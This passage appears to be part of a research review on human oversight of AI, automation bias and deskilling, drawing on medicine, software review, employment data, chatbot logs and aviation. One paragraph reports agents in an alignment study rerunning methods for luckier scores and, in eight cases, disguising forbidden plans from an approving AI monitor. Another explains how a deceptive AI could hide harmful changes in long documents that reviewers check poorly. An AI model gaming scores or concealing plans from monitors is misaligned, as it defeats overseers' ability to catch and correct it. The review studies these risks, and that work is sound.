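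Outside medicine, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to get more accurate answers by choosing between a person's answer and an AI's. They collected 1,586 questions on topics such as science, factual claims and deception, and used the person's answer only when the AI's confidence was low or the person's was higher. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time alone and 69.3% of the time when combined with people's answers.

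Human judgement could add little, because people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Perfect choices between their answers would have raised the score to about 78%. The method tested achieved almost none of that gain, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions where its confidence was lowest. The participants' accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions, not because they caught errors. They were ordinary people recruited online, and specialists would probably have corrected more of the AI's mistakes, especially on the graduate-level science questions.

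### Experiments in which the AI was made to err

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people would notice errors planted in a chatbot's answers. In three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer about half the puzzles correctly and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

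In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning. They consider it broader than automation bias, which in their view covers specific errors in responding to automated tools.

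The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. Accuracy is a fairer measure. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who could use it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, so its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. People with the chatbot were also more confident (77 versus 65 out of 100), even though half of its answers were wrong.

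In these results, people rejected 20.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Even if they had replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one, *h*/*f* in the formula for review would be only 2.8. At that ratio, human review improves an AI's answers only if the AI is right less than about 73% of the time.

Another of the experiments paid some people 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people who got neither the pay nor the feedback. They also rejected 7.8% of its right answers, so their review could improve on the AI's answers only if the AI was right less than about 84% of the time. Few jobs offer such fast feedback. A doctor may not learn for months, if ever, that a diagnosis was wrong.

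Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. Margondai and colleagues report an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists checked mammograms for breast cancer with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The figures for one AI may not apply to a better one, because people may check a reliable system less. Dell'Acqua (2022), also cited by Margondai and colleagues, gave recruiters AI systems of differing quality. Those with the better system read applications less carefully and made worse decisions than those with a deliberately imperfect one. If this happens generally, *h* falls as the AI improves, even though it needs to rise.

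### Open-ended research

The puzzles and most of the medical cases had known answers. Researchers often have to decide what would count as an answer, and two 2026 studies using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that this makes a big difference to how well AI does alone.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an AI agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and a separate budget for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

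The agents did nearly all the engineering by themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most of the faults, which surprised the researchers' colleagues. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' scientific judgement was much worse. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and wrote about negative results instead. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals, without success, and concluded that no such signals would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the resulting paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

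AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft in dozens of rounds of revision. But the agents treated fatal objections much like minor ones, and added caveats when they should have started again. These results don't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise good research, because they judged only two papers, both bad.

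The study covered only two papers, so it can't establish how well AI agents do research in general. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own answers to the same questions. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes when it tried one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues did not let a researcher redirect the agents halfway through, so the study doesn't show how much human judgement could add.

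In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a score to improve as they looked for ways to train AI models out of ten faults, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Standard tests measured how much each method helped. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

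Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents could keep trying. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, so some of it was luck. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a random error of about 2 points, the best score would be about 5 points too high. With only four methods, the number of human ideas, it would be about 2 points too high.

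Another test by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence on whether the agents needed human guidance. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. The agents therefore gained nothing from starting with a human idea, at least for faults that people already know how to measure.

People had still chosen the faults and the tests, and the agents in the first study had no such score to follow. This suggests that human judgement helps most in deciding what to aim for and how to recognise success. But the agents in the two studies also had different tools and ways of working together, which may explain part of the difference in results.

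### What accuracy tests leave out

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. If missing one of the AI's errors costs *k* times as much as overturning one of its right answers, review is worthwhile when

*h*/*f* > *a*/((1 − *a*)*k*).

Suppose a missed blood clot does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary scan. For an AI that is right 99% of the time, the ratio a reviewer needs then falls from 99 to about 5. The reviewer with a ratio of 8 would be worth keeping, even though they would lower the hospital's accuracy. A human veto over AI can also be worth keeping despite lowering accuracy, if disasters are harmful enough.

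The worst errors may be too rare to appear in an experiment. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases, researchers would need about 30,000 cases. Margondai and colleagues point out that people who monitor a system that rarely fails become less attentive over time, so a reviewer might miss the failure even if it appeared.

Deception is even harder to test, because a deceptive system could choose when to cause harm. In the experiments above, the AI made mistakes either by accident or because researchers had told it to. If reviewers catch 40% of errors overall but almost none in long technical documents, a deceptive system could put its harmful changes in those documents, and the 40% figure would overstate how well people could stop it.

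Xu and colleagues included three sets of questions about detecting deception. The AI did better than people on two of them. On the third, people got 50 of 60 questions right and the AI got 49. These results give little support to the hope that people are especially good at noticing lies, though experienced investigators might do better than volunteers.

Chen and colleagues used an AI to monitor the agents' reasoning and actions, and it flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these cases, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that approved proposals. Nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

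Some choices have no right answer to measure accuracy against. When a drug would extend a patient's life but make her sick, *a* has no meaning until she decides how much each matters to her. A doctor who adds nothing to the diagnosis could therefore still help her decide whether to take the drug. A trial could ask patients a year later whether they were content with the decision, but their answers would not settle whether they had chosen well, because people can learn to be content with a poor choice.

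## Workplace records, chat logs and surveys

Records from hospitals, employers and chatbot companies cover months or years of real work and decisions, which few experiments do. But nobody randomly assigned who used AI or when, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain what the records show.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four clinics in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. In late 2021 the clinics installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. Because the clinics were in a randomised trial, the software switched on and off automatically, running on some days and not on others.

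*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI software arrived with 648 from the three months after, done on days when the software was off. The same 19 doctors did both sets. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the software arrived and 22.4% after. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

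The trial's random assignment only determined which days had AI, so it doesn't protect this comparison from other changes over time. All the "before" examinations took place in autumn and most of the "after" ones in winter. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the clinics free to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. In a comment that Science Media Centre Spain (2025) republished from its British counterpart, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that this increase in workload might explain the result.

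The workload may have grown less than those figures suggest, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations and the clinics had also been doing screening ones before January. A change in the patients is harder to rule out, because people from a waiting list may have had fewer growths to find. The second group was slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but included more men, which would raise it. The fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. However, they divided age only into under and over 60, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

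With the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. These results don't settle the matter, because the doctors could have become careless or the patients could have had fewer growths.

The fall also varied a great deal between clinics:

| Clinic | Adenomas found before AI | Found after, on days without AI |
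|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The two clinics with the highest starting rates had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good few months give way to ordinary ones. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two thirds of the shortfall. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

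If AI did cause the fall, the doctors had probably grown used to software that would catch what they missed, and looked less carefully when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI. The doctors probably hadn't forgotten what an adenoma looks like, since they still did almost half of their examinations without AI in the second period. Either cause is equally bad for a patient whose growth is missed, but a careless habit might be easier to correct than a lost skill.

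The same habit would distort trials of the software. Anyone who compared only the days with and without AI in Poland would conclude that AI raised detection by about three percentage points, and miss that before AI was introduced, the doctors' detection rate had been higher than on either set of days.

### A Norwegian trial without a decline

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that tends to correlate with adenoma detection.

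| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse once it was gone. Of the experienced doctors, three improved between the first and last phases and three got worse.

This doesn't refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues think the harm may disappear after doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, and some doctors found its alerts distracting, so perhaps they never came to rely on it.

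The trial could also have missed a moderate loss. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret because they had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and beginners normally improve. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors performed almost exactly as they had at the start. Either they had already learned most of what practice could teach them, or AI had slowed their learning. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to say much about any one of them.

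A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, found that detection without AI held steady after AI came into use. But the doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI. Medicine therefore has one study that found a loss, for which there is a serious rival explanation, and another that found no loss but could have missed a moderate one. A better study would randomise the clinics and test every doctor on the same recorded examinations before and after, so that a change in patients could not affect the results.

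### Code that fewer people read

Catalini and colleagues predict that AI will produce more work than people can check. Software companies are a good place to test this, because they record who wrote each change to their code and who reviewed it. A programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague normally reads it before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company over 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use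 multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. They can't cleanly separate the rest of the increase from the effects of other changes across the company.

Pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. AI took over much of the work.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
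| Given a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

These percentages are easy to misread because the total number of pull requests grew so much. People commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. So more code went unreviewed because the company produced far more than its reviewers could read, not because they were neglecting their work.

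The code did not obviously get worse. Developers were no more likely than before to undo earlier changes. After an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Perhaps the reviews the company gave up had caught few errors, or the errors may take longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss some defects, service failures, and code that is becoming harder to maintain. Reviewing also teaches programmers how their colleagues' code works, so a team that approves changes without comment may understand its own product less well each year, which the study did not test.

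This was one unusually enthusiastic company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The typical rate was about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so it seems to come from a small number of very prolific people. The review rate fell below 30% among the heaviest automators. But the same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents came into use, so the people who automate most may always have cared less about review.

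Some companies have deliberately abandoned human code review. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers. Many of those surveyed use AI to help them review, for example by explaining a change or pointing out which parts deserve attention. This is assisted thinking, but a developer who follows the AI's advice on where to look is least likely to read the parts where it missed a problem.

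### Fewer beginners

Checking will also become scarcer if professions stop training people who can do it. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers to track employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It found no widespread loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% by June 2026, while in the other three fifths it rose by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

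Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The declines are in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment has held steady or grown where people use AI to complement their own work. It has fallen for young workers in jobs that depend on what textbooks can teach, and risen for experienced workers in jobs that depend on what people learn through practice and mentoring. If AI is the reason, employers are paying for practical knowledge while hiring fewer of the young people who would have gone on to acquire it.

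Economists still disagree about whether AI is the reason. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed a sharp rise in interest rates, which could have led companies to stop hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs or account for remote work. Researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

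Those are good replies, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves list several reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when they account for education. Some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. The gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys, and its size depends on how they adjust for firms' overall hiring. They say they cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused.

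The records also count jobs, not skills. A graduate who doesn't get a job at an accounting firm may learn accounting elsewhere, and one who does may learn faster with AI or hardly learn at all. Any shortage of experts would develop slowly. If a profession with forty-year careers permanently took on a fifth fewer beginners, it would have only 5% fewer members after ten years. The software company's code output tripled in little more than a year, so for now the growth in machine work puts much more pressure on checking than the fall in hiring does. The fall in hiring would be harder to reverse, however, because a company can slow its output within a month but needs years to train experienced programmers.

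### What people hand over in conversation

People also consult AI on decisions that have little to do with work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which users handed over their beliefs, values or actions. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, work at Anthropic.

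The researchers wanted to know whether a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A log doesn't reveal a person's true values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for each. In one kind of severe case, the chatbot agreed with a user who believed the government was watching him. In another, a user let it decide who was right in her arguments with her partner. In a third, users asked what to write to somebody they were dating and sent the reply word for word. The chatbot sometimes also told them how many hours to wait before sending it.

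No person read the conversations. A small AI model first removed irrelevant ones, such as ordinary programming requests. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential harm. Another step grouped similar conversations and described each group without identifying anyone. On a test set, the larger model's ratings matched people's or differed by one level in more than 95% of cases.

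Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for values and actions were lower but above one in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but under 1% of those about software.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because rare events are hard to count with an imperfect classifier. If the AI wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, most of the figure for false beliefs. A test that counts ratings one level apart as agreement can't rule this out. The screening step also misses about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which lowers the count.

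In a few conversations, users showed signs of actual harm. About one in 2,100 conversations contained evidence that the user had adopted a false belief, and about one in 5,600 contained evidence that the user had acted against their own values. Some users later said that a message the chatbot had written for them "wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person who asked for help with one decision every day for a year.

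Among the conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds. Ratings were well below average when there was evidence that a user had acted against her values, but above average when there was evidence that she had adopted a false belief, presumably because she didn't know it was false. This casts doubt on the idea that customers will push companies towards safer AI, since users who have been flattered into a delusion may rate the product well.

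Companies also use such preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They had it score up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not raise or lower the rate of harmful answers by much.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. But the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

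None of this evidence measures skill. Sharma and colleagues point out that somebody who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars hasn't lost any control over her life. A person may also lose some control while keeping the skill, as when a man who can write a good letter sends one he doesn't mean because a chatbot wrote it. The logs show that some people hand over personal decisions and often like doing so, but they don't show what those people could have decided alone.

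### What people report about themselves

Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. Many said their effort had moved from gathering information to checking it.

This may be sensible. Someone who asks a chatbot to alphabetize a list and barely glances at the result has lost nothing. The survey answers describe how much effort people thought they made on particular tasks, and a person can make less effort on a task today and still be just as able to do it tomorrow.

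Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI tools more frequently scored much lower on critical thinking. The correlation was about −0.68, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation. This is a strong association, but it doesn't show that anybody's thinking got worse. People who dislike hard thinking may be more inclined to use AI. Age could matter too, since the younger people in the survey used AI more and scored lower. If 25-year-olds used AI daily and scored 60 on a test, while 55-year-olds rarely used it and scored 70, a survey would find lower scores among AI users even if neither group's scores had changed since before chatbots existed.

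To show a decline, researchers must test the same people at least twice and compare them with a similar group that didn't use AI. A survey that asks everybody once can do neither. Asking people whether they have declined doesn't solve this, because people are poor judges of how AI affects them, as the Middlebury students were.

In a 2026 survey, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills because of AI. Clinicians know their own work better than pollsters do, so their fear is a good reason to run proper tests, but it doesn't measure lost skill. A doctor who has begun to miss more growths can't count the ones she doesn't see. News reports about the Polish study may also have increased some respondents' worry.

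In a June 2025 Pew Research Center poll of about 5,000 American adults, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% expected it to make them better. For solving problems, 38% expected AI to make people worse and 29% expected it to make them better. Earlier that year, Elon University asked about 300 technology experts how AI would change people by 2035. More of them expected harm than benefit to people's capacity to think deeply and their sense of control over their lives, but more expected benefit than harm to creativity and problem-solving. The experts were not a random sample, and both polls are more than a year old.

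The public and the experts may not disagree about creativity, because neither question specified whether it was about what people can do with AI or without it. Someone could reasonably expect that in 2035 a person will solve more problems than she does today if she has a chatbot, and fewer if she doesn't.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes human autonomy among the areas where AI poses risks. It concludes that AI may affect people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. It cites early evidence suggesting that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. It reports that tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and that a small share of them show signs of greater loneliness and less contact with other people.

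The randomised experiments on learning had mixed results, so the most we can say is that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. The evidence for automation bias is firmer. No one yet knows how many people lose abilities through ordinary use of AI, or whether they regain them when they stop.

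## What earlier machines did to human skill

Chatbots are too new for anyone to know how decades of relying on them would affect people's skills. Other machines have done part of people's thinking for longer, and their effects on skill have differed greatly between pilots, schoolchildren, drivers and Go players.

### The ironies of automation

By the early 1980s computers were taking over the controls of power stations and chemical plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this could make the operators' work harder. Designers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left people the rest, which mostly meant watching the machine and taking over when it failed. Something has usually gone wrong when operators take over, so they need more skill than in routine operation, but they have had less practice because the machine does the routine work.

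Suppose a tank must be heated by ten degrees. An experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments and the temperature rises smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and then overcorrects. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has only watched the machine for years may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, but later operators would never have that experience. In this report's terms, she predicted deskilling followed by never-skilling.

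Watching the machine is also hard. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers can add an alarm, but somebody has to notice if it stops working. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but operators can do that without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it decides better than people do, an operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

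Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. Her paper is short and has few measurements, and its argument applies only where people must be able to take over. A plant that can safely shut itself down doesn't need a skilled operator. Aviation is a good test of her argument because, as she pointed out, an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

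### Pilots without their automation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a route the pilots enter in advance. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted the pilots' mistakes.

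The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off, yet when the group flew that way towards an airport, they went off course on only one of 48 occasions. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, when they missed 12 of 32 target speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions.

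The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying. When they had to work out their position from radio beacons and a paper chart, without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error.

| Error when navigating without the computer | Pilots out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Misjudged the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Flew the wrong heading afterwards | 6 |
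| Did not set the final approach course | 4 |
| Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 |

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, then made some of the instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When one altimeter gave false readings, five pilots never compared it with the others, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 pilots flew so slowly that they set off the stall warning, which sounds when the wings are about to lose lift. Half set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

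Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they think about something else. That is plausible, but the study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Weaker navigators may also simply be more prone to daydreaming.

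The study also had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group, so it can't show that anybody got worse. Perhaps pilots always found navigation harder than steering. But a 1971 experiment makes it more likely that their skills did decline. Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees could still handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were. If this pattern is general, it is a problem for people who use AI, because AI mostly takes over the kind of skill that fades faster.

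### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the French air accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10 a.m., while the captain was resting, and two surprised co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude.

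One of the pilots pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled. The speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most, but by then the aircraft was outside the range in which it could fly safely. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back after about a minute and a half and did not recognise the stall either. The crew needed to push the nose down to recover, but they never did so for long enough, and the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

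Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. The automation disconnected at a difficult moment, and the people who took over had little time to work out what was happening. But "never-skilling" probably describes the co-pilots' problem better than "deskilling", because nobody had taught them how to deal with this situation. According to the BEA, neither had any in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in what to do there when the airspeed readings fail. They had practised stalls only at low altitude in a simulator, where they knew when the warning would come.

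The design of the cockpit made things worse. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but they displayed no message about it. The stall warning also cut out whenever the measured speed fell very low, so when the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose back up. This might have confused even a well-practised pilot, and the BEA found that other crews who lost their airspeed readings had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. But those crews had not strayed far from their flight paths, so Air France, Airbus and the regulators thought the existing procedure was good enough.

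In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed an earlier acquittal and convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, holding them "solely and entirely responsible" (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*, the court counted inadequate pilot training among the known risks the companies should have dealt with sooner. The court did not accept that the pilots were to blame for lacking a skill their employer had given them no chance to practise. The ruling is not final, since Airbus (2026) has said it will appeal.

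### Fewer accidents with rustier pilots

Flying has still become safer. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, there was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016, and one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025. In 2025 no airliner crashed because its crew lost control of it in the air, as Air France 447's did. The only earlier year without such a crash was 2020. Deaths rose to 394 in 2025, but two accidents caused more than three quarters of them.

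Better safety is compatible with worse pilots. The rate of accidents of this kind is roughly

how often the automation fails × how often pilots then fail to cope.

Suppose an airline's automation fails once in 10,000 flights and its pilots mishandle one failure in 100, causing one accident per million flights. The airline then installs better automation that fails once in 100,000 flights, but its pilots get so little practice that they mishandle one failure in 20. The pilots are now five times worse in an emergency, but accidents fall to one per two million flights. Passengers are safer after the change, and would be safer still if the airline also trained its pilots.

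IATA does not say how much of the improvement came from automation. Airports, maintenance and training have changed too, and a decade of figures isn't enough to separate their effects. The accident rate also doesn't measure how well pilots fly by hand, so it can't settle the worry about their skills.

### Calculators and computers

Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews that found calculators did not leave children unable to do arithmetic, as teachers had once feared they would. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally got better at paper-and-pencil mathematics. In fourth grade, at about age nine, however, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils. Ellington (2003) pooled 54 studies and found that pupils who had learned with calculators did better on tests that allowed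 them. On tests without calculators, their results were mixed but no worse overall.

These reviews are strong evidence that a machine can do part of a task without weakening the person using it. They are weaker evidence that calculators improve unaided performance, since Ellington found clear gains only when pupils kept the calculator for the test. The fourth-grade result may matter more than its size suggests, because nine-year-olds are often still learning multiplication and division, so the calculator did the work they were supposed to be practising.

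The most encouraging evidence for adults comes from Benge and Scullin (2025), who pooled 57 studies of more than 400,000 middle-aged and older people. Those who used computers, smartphones and the internet had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment than those who did not. If 20% of non-users were impaired, for example, about 10% of users would be. Benge and Scullin call this a "technological reserve", on the idea that using technology helps protect the mind, or at least helps people manage as they age.

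The direction of cause is hard to establish. People whose memory is failing may stop using computers because they can no longer work them, which would produce the same association. The difference remained when researchers accounted for education, income and health, and some studies followed people for years, but the early stages of dementia can last a long time before diagnosis. Technology may also have helped these people by making them think harder, since learning to use a new phone at 70 is fairly demanding. A chatbot that does their thinking for them might not have the same benefit.

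A well-known study by Sparrow and colleagues (2011) seemed to show that people remember facts less well if they expect to be able to look them up later. Margondai and colleagues decline to use it as evidence, because other researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce parts of it.

### Satellite navigation

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested the spatial memory of 50 regular drivers by having them find their way around virtual environments. Those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives did worse. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used satellite navigation most since the first test had declined the most.

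Dahmani and Bohbot found no sign that heavy users of satellite navigation had started out with a worse opinion of their own abilities. This makes it a little less likely that they used it more because they already had a poor sense of direction. However, people often misjudge their own abilities, and a result from only 13 people probably exaggerates any true effect.

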